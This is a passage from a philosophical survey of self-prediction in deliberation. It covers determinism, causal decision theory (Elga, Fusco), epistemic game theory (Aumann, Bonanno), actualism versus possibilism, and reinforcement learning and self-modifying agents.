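Cohen tries to show that this answer isn't enough. In his example, Betty can press a left button to receive $1,000 or a right button to send the money to Oxfam. She believes that neuroscientists have tossed a coin to decide which button she will press. They will make her slightly more or less selfish while she deliberates, so that she decides on the button they have selected, but she doesn't know which one. Cohen argues that Betty satisfies all the conditions that Pereboom and the others propose, since her deliberation still leads to her decision and her decision to her act. But he thinks that she can't rationally deliberate about which button to press.

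Cohen's reason is roughly that nobody can rationally deliberate about whether to allow an event if she believes that someone else's act will settle whether it happens and that she can't affect that act. Someone watching billiards on television, for example, can't deliberate about which ball the player will pocket. Cohen then changes Betty's story in stages, replacing the neuroscientists first with people who programmed her at birth, then with her community's training practices, and finally with just the past and the laws of nature. He finds no relevant difference between these cases and concludes that a determinist can't rationally deliberate either.

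Caruso replies that Betty differs from the television viewer because the causes of her act work through her own decision. Cohen considered making an exception to his principle for a person's own decisions, but thought it would be ad hoc. The exception makes sense, though, because deliberation is supposed to affect what happens through decisions. Given this exception, Caruso concludes that Betty can deliberate despite the neuroscientists. Nelkin, who also thinks determinists can deliberate, disagrees about a similar case of manipulation.

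The diner may be able to deliberate even if Betty can't. In Cohen's story, Betty presses the selected button even if she judges the other one best. If she believes this, she believes her judgement makes no difference to what she does, much like someone who has judged the locked door best. She satisfies Pereboom's condition only because it covers just what would normally happen. An ordinary determinist doesn't believe that her own judgement makes no difference, since she can think that the past determines her acts partly by determining her judgements.

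### Which disputes turn on the word "can"

Whether a determinist contradicts herself depends partly on what "can" means. Chevarie-Cossette (2020), in *Sceptical Deliberations*, points out that a determinist may reasonably believe that determinism leaves people able to do otherwise. If "she can order white" means roughly that she would order it if she chose to, the diner can believe she can order either wine. Even if this account of "can" is wrong, a reasonable mistake about it doesn't make her deliberation irrational. Cohen avoids this reply by assuming that determinism rules out doing otherwise, and by counting a deliberator as rational only if she has no false belief about this.

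Chevarie-Cossette also thinks van Inwagen requires too much. Someone choosing between two streets on the way to work might not believe that either is clear, but she can assume that both are in order to decide. She only needs to lack the belief that one of them is blocked.

A more substantive question concerns people who believe that they never have real alternatives, whom Chevarie-Cossette calls leeway sceptics. He argues that they usually can't deliberate rationally:

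1. A person can rationally deliberate between two acts only if she can rationally decide on one of them.
2. She can't rationally decide on either act while believing that one of the two, she doesn't know which, is something she can't do.
3. A leeway sceptic believes this when she deliberates.

The second premise seems right for Beau, who wants to see one of two films and knows that one of them is no longer showing. If he decides on a film, he still doesn't know whether he can see it. The premise is less clearly right for Skye, a leeway sceptic deciding whether to run or swim. Once she has decided to run, she can predict that she will run and infer that she can. Chevarie-Cossette accepts this, but says that for a moment between deciding and predicting, Skye is committed to something she thinks she may be unable to do. The problem lasts much longer if she decides to visit her mother in two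 weeks but suspects that she won't go, because as a leeway sceptic she must also suspect that she can't.

The momentary problem arises only if deciding and predicting are separate steps. On Joyce's view, a decision is already a belief about what one is deciding, so Skye has her evidence as soon as she has decided. This doesn't help with the visit to her mother, where she doubts that her decision will last.

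### Betting on the past and the laws

Determinism also creates a problem for how causal decision theory compares options. Under this theory, an agent compares her options while holding fixed whatever she can't influence. In his blog post *Decision-making under determinism*, Schwarz points out that this includes both the past and the laws of nature. But if determinism is true, these together entail what she will do, so holding both fixed leaves her only one act to consider.

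In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, Arif Ahmed imagines Suzie, who believes in determinism and also believes that she is free to choose either of two bets. Both bets are on the proposition P, that the state of the world yesterday would cause her to take Bet 2 now. Bet 1 wins $10 if P is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. Bet 1 is better by $9 whether P is true or false, so causal decision theory seems to recommend it. But if Suzie takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1, whereas if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1.

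Schwarz disagrees with Ahmed about this case. P implies that Suzie will take Bet 2, so it isn't only about the past, and it may be within her control. He agrees with Ahmed that, in another case, a person should bet on deterministic laws she believes in.

*Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) combines the two kinds of case in a way that avoids Schwarz's objection. An agent has credence 0.9 in D, a deterministic theory of the laws. H is a proposition only about the state of the world at the start of 1900, and H and D together entail that she raises her hand. She faces two problems, in each of which she must either raise her hand or keep it down, but the payoffs differ. In the laws problem, she cares only about betting correctly on D. In the 1900 problem, she cares about whether H is true and about a small reward for keeping her hand down.

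| Act | Laws problem, D true | Laws problem, D false | 1900 problem, H true | 1900 problem, H false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise hand | 1 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Keep it down | 0 | 1 | 1,001,000 | 1,000 |

It seems obvious that she should raise her hand in the laws problem, since D is probably true. In the 1900 problem, keeping her hand down is worth 1,000 more whether or not H is true, just as taking both boxes is in Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist will therefore want her to raise her hand in the laws problem and keep it down in the 1900 problem.

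Elga proves that no theory of a very general kind can recommend both. The proof covers any theory that values an act by the credences an agent has on the supposition that she performs it, which includes evidential decision theory and the main causal theories. Write P_up for her credences on the supposition that she raises her hand, and P_down for those on the supposition that she keeps it down. To recommend raising it in the laws problem, the theory needs P_up(D) to be greater than P_down(not-D). If she raises her hand and D is true, H is true as well. If she keeps it down and H is true, D must be false. Therefore

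P_up(H) ≥ P_up(D) > P_down(not-D) ≥ P_down(H).

So H is more likely if she supposes that she raises her hand, and if the prize for H is large enough, she should raise her hand in the 1900 problem too. For example, if her credence in D is 0.9 whichever act she supposes, P_up(H) is at least 0.9 and P_down(H) is at most 0.1. Raising her hand is then worth at least 900,000, and keeping it down is worth at most 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 101,000.

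She could instead hold the past fixed, as Ramsey and Price recommend. If her credence in H is 0.5 whichever act she supposes, she should keep her hand down in the 1900 problem. But then P_up(D) is at most 0.5 and P_down(not-D) is at least 0.5, so in the laws problem betting on D is no better than betting against it, even though she is 90% confident that D is true. This is a drawback of treating her choice as having no prior causes, since D implies that it has some.

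Elga describes several ways out but doesn't choose between them. One is to say that an agent's choice influences the laws, which is easier to accept if laws only summarize what happens. Another is to accept that she should raise her hand in the 1900 problem, as evidential decision theorists do. According to Elga, the causal theory that Sandgren and Williamson (2020) support in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* ignores combinations of acts and circumstances that the laws rule out. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* changes how the theory treats suppositions about the laws, either by allowing impossible worlds or by describing the bets differently.

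### Fusco's answer

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, accepts Elga's proof but denies that it refutes causal decision theory. The proof assumes that the agent uses the same credences in both problems. Fusco argues that the prizes give the agent information about what she will do. As her credences about her own act change, her credences about what the laws and the past predict change too. By the time she acts, her credences may differ between the two problems.

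Fusco illustrates this with a woman in Hoboken, New Jersey, who can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. She begins with a credence of 0.75 that she will stay, and faces one of two problems, each with a predictor she trusts completely. In the first, the predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if he predicted that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if he predicted that she would go. The expected value of staying is 0.75 × $10 = $7.50, and that of going is 0.25 × $15 = $3.75. On Skyrms's account of deliberation, she therefore becomes more confident that she will stay, until she is certain. In the second, the predictor has put $20 in the woman's bank account if she predicted that the woman would stay, and there is $5 waiting in Secaucus either way. Going is always worth $5 more, so the woman becomes certain that she will go, even though she started with the same credence as in the first problem.

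Similarly, Elga's agent can become confident in the laws problem that she will raise her hand and that H is true, but confident in the 1900 problem that she will keep her hand down and that H is false. She can't avoid this result by facing both problems at once, because the combined payoffs create a different problem. If winning the bet on the laws pays $2,000 and keeping her hand down pays $1,000, keeping it down is no longer better in every case, and causal decision theory doesn't require it.

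Fusco also departs from Skyrms by allowing the woman to go to Secaucus for the $15. Going looks worse at first, but once she is confident that she will go, it looks better. Fusco therefore allows her to become more confident that she will take an option even if this lowers her expected payoff for a while.

Spohn and Levi couldn't use this answer, because it relies on credences about the agent's present options. They would also have trouble with Elga's 1900 problem itself. Someone certain of D is also certain that H is true if and only if she raises her hand, so any credence she has about H is also a credence about her choice.

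Fusco compares her answer with one that Joyce gave to Ahmed in 2016. By her account, Joyce held that if D is true, the agent isn't facing a decision, because one of her apparent options is impossible, so a theorist can ignore the cases in which D is true. Applied literally to the laws problem, this would lead the agent to bet against a theory she is 90% confident in. Fusco thinks Joyce is right on a strict understanding of determinism, but adds that even if one option is impossible, the agent can choose which one she believes is impossible. If the agent couldn't do this, Fusco would also doubt that she had a decision to make. Fusco's answer therefore depends on something like Velleman's epistemic freedom, and faces the same objection, that being able to make a belief true doesn't justify forming it.

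## Whether players in a game can know their own strategies

In a game, every player both chooses and predicts the other players' choices, whereas in Newcomb's problem one person chooses and another predicts. What Ann should do depends on what Bob will do, and what he should do depends on what she will do, so she has to consider how likely he thinks each of her acts is. Game theorists usually represent this by assigning probabilities to everyone's acts, so their models often give Ann a credence about her own act, or certainty about it. Levi thought an agent should not have either while deliberating.

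### A model in which players know what they do

Epistemic game theory studies how players' beliefs about one another affect their choices. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, set out one of its best-known models. The model has a set of states, each of which describes the situation completely, including what every player does. Each player has an information partition, which divides the states into groups. The player knows which group contains the actual state, but not which state in that group it is. Each player also has a prior, which is the probability she assigns to each state before she learns the group. Under Aumann's common prior assumption, all the players have the same prior, so they disagree only when they have different information.

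He added the "modest assumption" that players know their own acts. If Ann can't tell two states apart, she does the same thing in both.

Aumann's theorem concerns correlated equilibrium. Suppose a mediator picks a combination of acts at random and privately tells each player their own part. The mediator's plan is a correlated equilibrium if nobody can expect to gain by disobeying while the others obey. Let p(a, b) be the probability that the mediator tells Ann to do a and Bob to do b, and let u(a, b) be her payoff if they do. Then for every act a she might hear, and every alternative a′, the sum over Bob's acts b must satisfy

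Σ p(a, b) × [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0,

and the same must hold for Bob.

Aumann proved that players will behave as if they had such a mediator if, in every state, each of them chooses an act with the highest expected payoff given their information. In the proof, Ann's act is at least as good as any alternative within each group of states. Weighting these comparisons by each group's probability and adding them up over all the groups in which she does a gives the inequality above. Requiring everyone to be rational in every state amounts to common knowledge of rationality, which means that everyone is rational, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

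### Chicken

Two drivers, Ann and Bob, approach each other on a narrow road, and each can yield or drive on. The table gives Ann's payoff first and then Bob's.

| | Bob yields | Bob drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Ann yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Ann drives on | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

This game has three Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies in which each player's strategy is best given the others'. In two of them, one driver yields and the other drives on. In the third, each yields with probability 2/3 and expects a payoff of 2/3 × 7 = 4⅔. On the traditional view, drivers in the third equilibrium choose at random. Aumann thought that each driver could know his own choice, and that the 2/3 could describe the other driver's uncertainty about it.

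A mediator can help them do better. Suppose the mediator picks one of the three outcomes other than the crash, each with probability 1/3. If Ann hears "drive on", she knows that the mediator told Bob to yield, so obeying brings her 7 and yielding would bring her 6. If she hears "yield", Bob is equally likely to have heard either message, so she compares

yielding: 1/2 × 6 + 1/2 × 2 = 4,

driving on: 1/2 × 7 + 1/2 × 0 = 3.5.

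Obeying is best in both cases, and the same is true for Bob. Each driver's expected payoff is (6 + 2 + 7) / 3 = 5. They couldn't both expect this much from any Nash equilibrium or from a lottery among the Nash equilibria.

Before Ann hears the message, her prior credence that she will yield is 2/3. Once she hears it, that credence becomes 1 or 0. The model contains no stage at which she has heard the message and is still deciding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) explains that much of this literature deliberately describes players who have already decided but don't yet know what the others have decided. This makes it easy to check whether each player's choice was rational given her expectations.

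### Levi's objection and the outside observer

Levi objected to both the common prior and common knowledge of rationality. Rabinowicz explains that each assumption conflicts with a different thesis. The common prior assigns a probability to every combination of acts. Adding the probabilities of the combinations in which Ann yields gives her a credence of 2/3 that she will yield, which the strong thesis rules out. Common knowledge of rationality implies that Ann knows she is rational. If she can also work out that yielding is her only rational response to the message, she knows before deciding that she will yield, which the weak thesis rules out.

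Aumann had considered a similar worry, that including Ann's act in the description of a state takes away her freedom to choose. He replied that the model "describes the point of view of an outside observer", who doesn't know what the players will do. Ann can do whatever she wants, and her act is part of the state only because Bob doesn't know what it will be. Her evidence about Bob's choice is the information that leads to her own choice, not the choice itself. In Chicken, hearing "yield" lowers her credence that Bob will yield from 2/3 to 1/2, even if she then drives on.

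This doesn't fully answer Levi, because the observer's prior is also Ann's. Aumann held that each player must first look at the situation as an outsider would, since the others don't know what information she has received. But Levi allowed people to predict their later choices, so he could accept Ann's credence of 2/3 if she has it only before she starts to deliberate. Timing doesn't remove the problem with common knowledge of rationality, because that assumption holds in every state and so also applies while Ann is deciding whether to obey.

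Rabinowicz did not know whether theorists could relax the common prior assumption and keep the results that depend on it. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, also calls the assumption controversial. Aumann showed that much weaker conclusions follow if players have different priors. In one of his examples, Ann and Bob each have two risky acts and a safe one. Bob pays Ann 9 if they choose the same risky act, and she pays him 9 if they choose different risky acts. If both play safe, Bob pays Ann 1. With a common prior, rational players always play safe. With different priors, Ann may think there is a 2/3 chance that they will match, while Bob thinks there is a 2/3 chance that they won't. Each then expects to win 2/3 × 9 − 1/3 × 9 = 3, although one can win only what the other loses.

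Allowing different priors wouldn't satisfy Levi, since each player would still have a prior about her own acts. A more promising change is to separate the messages from the acts. When Ann compares 4 with 3.5, she uses only her credence about Bob's act given her message. The proof then weights such comparisons by the probabilities of the messages, which are not her acts. The theorem therefore seems to need only a shared prior about the messages and correct beliefs about how the other players respond to theirs. To keep the strong thesis, Ann would also have to have no credence that she will obey, because that credence and the probabilities of the messages would together give her a credence that she will yield.

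### Identical players

Gilboa (1993), in *Can Free Choice Be Known?*, examined the problem using the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect. In a typical version, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. A player therefore gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does. But some people argue that if the players are rational and identical, they will do the same thing, so each is choosing between 2 and 1 and should cooperate. Gilboa argued that, whether or not this reasoning is sound, it points to a possible inconsistency in standard accounts of knowledge and decision. He recommended that theorists avoid assuming that people know their own choices.

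Bonanno, in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, explains the problem with assuming in a model that players know their own strategies. Suppose Ann cooperates and knows it. To judge whether this is rational, a theorist has to ask what would happen if she defected, but she considers it impossible that she defects. Aumann's definition of rationality handles this by changing her act while keeping her beliefs about Bob fixed. If she believes that Bob will cooperate, defecting would give her a payoff of 3, so her cooperation is irrational. But if she thinks that Bob would have defected had she defected, she will conclude that defecting would have given her a payoff of 1.

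The standard definition excludes this answer by assuming that Ann should expect the same of Bob whichever act she considers. Bonanno thinks her belief may be far-fetched but isn't necessarily irrational, since a common cause could make the two players choose alike. Game theorists already accept such beliefs about other people. In Aumann's example, a player expects two others to act alike because they went to the same business school, though neither influences the other. A causal decision theorist can reply that Ann's case is different because she is the one choosing, and her choice doesn't affect Bob's.

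In the published version of his paper, which Bonanno quotes, Gilboa limited his recommendation to the moment of choice, which he called an "atom of decision". He thought people could be quite sure that they wouldn't decide to jump out of the window tomorrow.

Gilboa also proposed a way to make common knowledge of rationality consistent. In *A Note on the Consistency of Game Theory*, he distinguishes conceivable states from possible ones and requires players to choose rationally only in the possible ones. A theorist can then describe what would happen if Ann chose badly, even though she knows that she won't. This wouldn't satisfy Levi, who held that an act is an option for Ann only if it is a serious possibility for her.

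### Believing that the others are rational

Schick suggested a simpler remedy, which Rabinowicz develops. The first step replaces common knowledge of rationality with common belief, because players act on their beliefs whether or not these are true. But common belief still requires Ann to believe that she herself is rational. The second step therefore requires each player to believe only that the others are rational, that the others believe this about everyone other than themselves, and so on. Rabinowicz calls this mutual belief in rationality.

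A game by Andrés Perea shows how mutual belief works. In it, Ann chooses c or d while Bob chooses e, f or g. Bonanno (2021) discusses the game for another purpose in *Rational play in games*.

| | Bob: e | Bob: f | Bob: g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: c | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: d | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 4, 0 |

Bob always does worst with g. If Ann believes he is rational, she expects e or f, so c gives her 2 and d only 1. If Bob believes that Ann is rational and that she believes he is, he expects c and chooses e. No step requires either player to believe in their own rationality. Bob assumes that Ann believes he is rational, but he need not believe it himself.

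Many game theorists already use definitions of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes models called type spaces, in which each player assigns probabilities only to the other players' acts and beliefs. In these models, common belief in rationality doesn't include any belief about one's own rationality. Theorists usually add that players are certain of their own strategies, but the reasoning about Perea's game doesn't depend on that assumption.

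### Points that play never reaches

Rabinowicz accepts that games with several stages are different, because a player may need to predict her own later moves. Levi allowed such predictions and concluded from them that choosing a complete strategy at the start differs from choosing one move at a time, though theorists often treat the two as equivalent. If Ann chooses the whole strategy now, all its moves are current options, so on his view she shouldn't predict any of them. If she chooses only her first move, she can predict the rest.

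Strategies also include moves that nobody ever makes. Suppose Ann can decline to play Perea's game and take 3, leaving Bob with nothing. She should, because c gives her at most 2, and d gives her more than 1 only if Bob chooses g, which he has no reason to do. Bob therefore never moves, but a strategy specifies an act for every point where a player might have to choose, so each state in a standard model includes what Bob would have done.

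Backward induction and forward induction both predict that Ann will end the game at once, but they give different answers about what Bob would do if she didn't. Backward induction starts with the last part of the game and treats it as a separate game, so Bob would choose e, as before. Forward induction takes account of how the players got there. If Ann gave up a certain 3, she can't have been planning to choose c, so she must have been hoping for the 4 that d might bring. Bob should then expect d and choose f.

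Bonanno distinguishes three things that "Bob plays f" might mean if he never gets to move:

- Bob planned before the game to choose f.
- In the most similar situation in which he did get to move, he would choose f.
- Ann believes that he would choose f.

Bob can know his plan because he made it. It is less clear that he can know what he would do if Ann surprised him, since he would then have a new reason to reconsider. He may also have no idea what Ann believes.

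In 1995 Aumann used strategies of this kind to prove that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward-induction outcome in games where players see all earlier moves. His players know their whole strategies and are rational even at points that play doesn't reach. Robert Stalnaker argued in 1996 that theorists should start from beliefs, which can be false, instead of knowledge. On that approach, what Bob would do depends partly on how he would revise his beliefs after a surprise. For example, if Ann's refusal of the 3 made him doubt her rationality, he might not be confident in choosing either e or f. In the same year, Dov Samet modelled what players would know if the game had reached a given point. His states describe only the moves that players actually make.

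In another of Bonanno's examples, what one player would do matters only through what the others believe she would do. Two players each decide whether to leave an arrangement. If either left, a third player would choose L or R without knowing which of them had left. The first player stays because she expects L, and the second stays because he expects R. They can't both be right, and if they agreed about the third player's response, one of them would leave. The third player does best if they both stay, so she would refuse to say what she would do if asked. The other two would act the same way whether or not she had a plan.

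### Beliefs before the choice

Some theorists, including Skyrms, let players have credences about their own acts throughout deliberation. Pacuit, in *Dynamic Models of Rational Deliberation in Games*, discusses models in which each player settles on a choice by repeatedly revising her beliefs about her own acts and about her opponents.

Bonanno's (2018) *Behavior and deliberation in perfect-information games* models a player who is about to move as having beliefs about what will follow each available act, but no belief about which act she will choose. For each available act, she considers at least one state possible in which she performs it. The actual state still fixes what she does, so a theorist can judge her act by the beliefs she had beforehand.

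Suppose Ann believes that she will get 3 if she ends the game and 2 if she continues. She considers two kinds of state possible, those where she ends the game and those where she continues. Her beliefs are the same in both, but she acts rationally only in the states where she ends the game. Because her beliefs already cover both acts, nobody has to ask what would have happened if she had acted differently.

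Bonanno counts an act as irrational only if the player believes that another act is sure to bring her more. This doesn't require probabilities, so his models are compatible with both the weak and the strong thesis. They also yield familiar results for games in which players see all earlier moves. If no player moves more than once, the outcome is that of a Nash equilibrium whenever every player who gets to move

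- has no false beliefs,
- acts rationally, and
- is certain what will follow each of her possible acts.

Every Nash equilibrium outcome can also arise in this way. The first condition is necessary because Ann might otherwise give up a sure payoff of 1, mistakenly believing that Bob will make a move that suits her, and end up with 0. To get the backward-induction outcomes, Bonanno also assumes that the first player believes later players will meet these conditions, believes that they will believe this of the players after them, and so on.

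Levi had replied to Rabinowicz that "perhaps" game theory could do without common priors and common knowledge of rationality, but that someone needed to find out. Bonanno's results show that, for these games, it can do without the assumption that players know what they are about to choose. They don't replace Aumann's theorem, which also covers simultaneous-move games. In such games, Ann could believe before choosing that Bob will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects, and it would then be rational for her to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A theorist who rejects this reasoning has to add a separate requirement that she expect the same of Bob whichever act she considers.

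## What to assume about one's own later choices

In a game with several stages, a player's first move may depend on what she expects to do later. The same is true of any act that is only the first step of a plan. Most defenders of the strong thesis allow an agent to have credences about her later choices. Whether she may use those credences to decide what to do now is more controversial, since the later choices will also be up to her.

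### Professor Procrastinate

The standard example comes from Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, so it would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting it off, although nothing would prevent him from writing it. That would be the worst outcome, because the book might never get a review, whereas someone else could write one if he declined.

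The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the case to a 1978 paper by Holly Smith and defines the two main answers. Possibilists hold that a person ought to do whatever belongs to the best series of acts they can perform over their life, so Procrastinate ought to accept. Actualists hold that what a person ought to do depends partly on what they would freely do afterwards, so Procrastinate ought to decline. Possibilists object that this frees him from an obligation because of his own fault. An actualist can reply that accepting doesn't help the book's author if Procrastinate never writes the review.

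Actualism seems to give Procrastinate two duties that he can't both fulfil. He ought to decline, because he wouldn't write the review if he accepted, but he also ought to accept and write it, since that is his best plan. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter's answer that he can still do everything he ought to do. If he did accept and write, he would have had no duty to decline, because that duty depends on his not writing after accepting. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) explains that they also distinguished how to evaluate options from which options to compare. Accepting is an alternative to declining, while accepting and writing is an alternative to other complete plans.

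Philosophers usually discuss the case as if there were a fact about what Procrastinate would do. *Probabilism* (2023) proposes a third answer for agents whose future is open. Even if there is such a fact, Procrastinate has only a credence about it. Suppose a review by him is worth 10, a review by someone else 6, and no review 0. If p is his credence that he would write the review after accepting, then accepting is worth 10p and declining is worth 6, so he should decline unless p is above 0.6.

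### Choosing a plan and choosing a step

Decision theorists distinguish three ways of dealing with one's later choices. A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now and takes its first step, without asking whether she will carry out the rest. A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will do at each later point and picks the best first step given those predictions. A resolute chooser adopts a plan and later follows it because she adopted it, even if another act then looks more attractive.

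A naive Procrastinate accepts, fails to write and gets 0. If he is sophisticated and expects to fail, he declines and gets 6. Only a resolute Procrastinate gets 10, but he can't become resolute just by seeing that it would get him more. If he has abandoned many such plans, he has evidence that he will abandon this one, just as Vavova's runner has evidence from her broken exercise resolutions.

Procrastinate's case also illustrates Levi's claim that choosing a whole plan differs from choosing one step at a time. If he chooses a whole plan, writing is part of his present choice, so the strong thesis rules out a credence about whether he will write, and "accept and write" is the best plan. If he chooses only his reply to the invitation, he may have a credence of 0.2 that he would write after accepting. Accepting is then worth 2, so he should decline.

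The economist Peter Hammond had argued that if the two ways of choosing are equivalent, rational agents must be able to rank all their options. Levi believed that people with conflicting values or indeterminate probabilities may reasonably leave some options unranked, so he welcomed a reason to reject the equivalence.

However, the case gives no special support to the strong thesis. Hájek could agree that the credence of 0.2 matters to only one of the choices, because Procrastinate has control now over whether he writes in only one of the two descriptions. Procrastinate also isn't certain that he would write the review if he chose to, so "accept and write" isn't yet one of his options by Levi's own standard.

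### Planning around one's own failings

In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, the philosopher Stephen White accepts Spohn and Levi's point that a credence about one's present choice is no reason for or against making that choice. Suppose someone in bed took the fact that she would probably stay there as a reason to get up. If this persuaded her, she would no longer be likely to stay, and her reason would disappear. But White thinks predictions about one's later choices can be reasons. In his main example, a person would like to phone her mother on Mother's Day, but expects from past calls that she will say something cruel. White thinks she may reasonably send an email instead, even though she could phone and be kind.

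Berislav Marušić, whose work Vavova drew on, calls it "epistemic evasion" to use evidence to settle a question one should settle by deciding. On his view, the caller treats her own cruelty as if it weren't up to her. White replies that the caller can accept full responsibility for what she would say and still doubt that a resolution made now would last through the call, so she can't settle the matter yet.

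White does think that some predictions of this kind are in bad faith. In one example, a friend has told Pierre an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly reveal this one eventually, so he decides to reveal it now, when it will make him popular. This choice has the higher expected value, since he would probably betray his friend later anyway and gain less by it. White thinks that Pierre is giving in to his fault, while the caller is trying to limit the harm that hers would do.

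To explain the difference, White compares three courses of action:

- A, the ideal course, such as phoning and being kind;
- B, the second-best course, such as sending an email;
- C, the course that begins like A but goes wrong, such as phoning and being cruel.

A reason to prefer B to C can justify choosing B only if it isn't also a reason to prefer B to A. The caller's wish to spare her mother's feelings is a reason to prefer an email to a cruel call, but not to a kind call, so it can justify sending the email. Pierre's wish to be popular is a reason to tell the secret now rather than later, but it is also a reason to tell it now rather than keep it, so it can't justify telling it now. By the same test, Procrastinate may decline so that the book gets a review, but not to gain free weekends.

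White calls this an "anti-opportunism constraint", and he is unsure whether it is enough. In his example, Patty is trying to quit smoking but keeps a nearly full packet of cigarettes, because she will probably start again and would then save $10. Her wish to save money doesn't conflict with quitting, so the constraint allows her to keep the packet, even though throwing it away would help her quit. White considers giving less weight to the costs of failure when an act supports a person's resolve. But he grants that an ordinary calculation might also favor throwing the packet away, since even a slightly better chance of quitting may be worth more than $10.

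In *Rules, Rights, and Hedges*, Schwenkler and Bierson explain the same cases with a distinction from Elizabeth Anscombe. A reason, in her sense, points to something good or bad that an act would bring about or avoid. A *logos*, such as a rule, a right or a promise, limits which acts a person may consider. If a chess player has already moved her king, the rules forbid her to castle, however much castling would help.

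Expected failure weakens Anscombe's kind of reason because it makes the plan less likely to achieve its purpose and may add costs, such as the price of a plane ticket that a nervous flyer won't use. A person who may not follow through on a better course can therefore hedge by choosing a safer one. But a promise doesn't bind someone only because keeping it has good results, so she can't set it aside merely because she will probably break it. Procrastinate may decline the invitation if he is free to do so. Once he has accepted, he may not drop the review for a more interesting project on the grounds that he is more likely to finish the project.

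Promises can still have exceptions. Schwenkler and Bierson imagine someone with a gambling addiction who has promised to attend a party and then learns that it will be in a Las Vegas casino. They think she is allowed to stay away if she is likely to gamble and put her family's finances at risk. Ruin is a serious enough danger to justify breaking the promise, whether it comes from her own weakness or from something else.

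Schwenkler and Bierson also offer counterexamples to White. In one, a billionaire will make a huge gift to charity if a parent trains for a marathon and finishes it, but registering would mean missing a child's piano recital. The parent doubts that they would keep up the training. The recital would be a reason to decline even if success were certain, so White's constraint excludes it. Schwenkler and Bierson find it incredible that the parent isn't allowed even to count it.

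Another of their examples is a cowardly person who is also slightly weaker than the next candidate for a firefighting job. Because the next candidate is stronger, public safety favours declining the job even over doing it bravely, so White's constraint seems to exclude public safety altogether. White could answer that the danger from weak muscles and the danger from cowardice are separate reasons, and that his constraint excludes only the first. This answer doesn't help with the recital example, which involves only one reason.

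Schwenkler and Bierson's own account depends on knowing which commitments are *logoi*. They think a former smoker who quit by making a resolution shouldn't bring good cigarettes to a meeting where she expects to relapse, but someone who quit by weighing whether each cigarette was worth smoking might bring them. This is harder to accept than the verdict about Pierre, because the smoker can revise a rule she made for herself, whereas Pierre can't release himself from his obligation to his friend.

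### On-policy and off-policy learning

Learning algorithms also rely on assumptions about later choices. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards. In a state s it performs an act a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state s′. Many such programs keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), each of which predicts the total reward that will follow if the program does a in s. This total depends on what the program does next, and two standard algorithms treat the next act differently. Q-learning revises its estimate by the rule

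Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a)],

where the maximum is over all the acts b available in s′. SARSA uses

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)],

where a′ is the act the program actually performs in s′. The learning rate α determines how far each experience moves the estimate, and γ how much later rewards count. The name SARSA stands for state, action, reward, state, action.

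SARSA is on-policy because it values an act by what the program will go on to do, including any random acts it performs to explore. Q-learning, which is off-policy, instead values an act as if the program will choose the best acts afterwards, whether or not it does.

Suppose a program can take a path along an edge that pays 10 or a safe path that pays 8. On the edge path there is a 10% chance that a later random step will send the program over, so that it ends with −100 instead of 10. Leaving out discounting, the off-policy value of the edge path is 10, because the best later step never goes over. Its on-policy value is

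0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1.

Q-learning therefore ranks the edge higher, while SARSA ranks the safe path higher. If the chance of a slip were below about 1.8%, SARSA would also rank the edge higher, since 10 − 110 × 0.018 is about 8.

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto ran an experiment of this kind for their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. A program had to cross a grid beside a cliff. Each step gave a reward of −1, and a fall gave −100 and sent the program back to the start. They compared two learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, both of which took a random step 10% of the time. Q-learning learned the shortest path, which runs along the edge and gives a total reward of −13 without a fall, while SARSA learned a longer path further from the edge. But Q-learning sometimes fell, and its total reward during learning was about −50 per attempt, compared with about −25 for SARSA. Sutton and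 Barto noted that if the random steps gradually stopped, both algorithms would end up on the shortest path.

Off-policy valuation resembles possibilism because it is based on what the program could achieve from the next state, while on-policy valuation resembles actualism. The comparison doesn't extend to bad faith, because a random step isn't a fault that SARSA could overcome by trying harder.

### Agents whose later acts may change

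An agent might also be able to change its own policy. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes ideal agents whose every action both affects the world and chooses the policy that will select the next action. An "ignorant" agent values the future as if its current policy will continue, while a "realistic" agent values it according to the policy that will actually be in force.

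Suppose an agent earns 1 at each step, and each later step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. Working normally forever is then worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. The agent can also take an act that earns 1 but damages its policy, so that it earns nothing afterwards. The ignorant agent also values this act at 10 and may perform it, but the realistic agent values it at 1. Everitt and colleagues proved that ignorant agents are indifferent between such changes. They also proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose acts that are optimal by its original goals in the situations it actually reaches.

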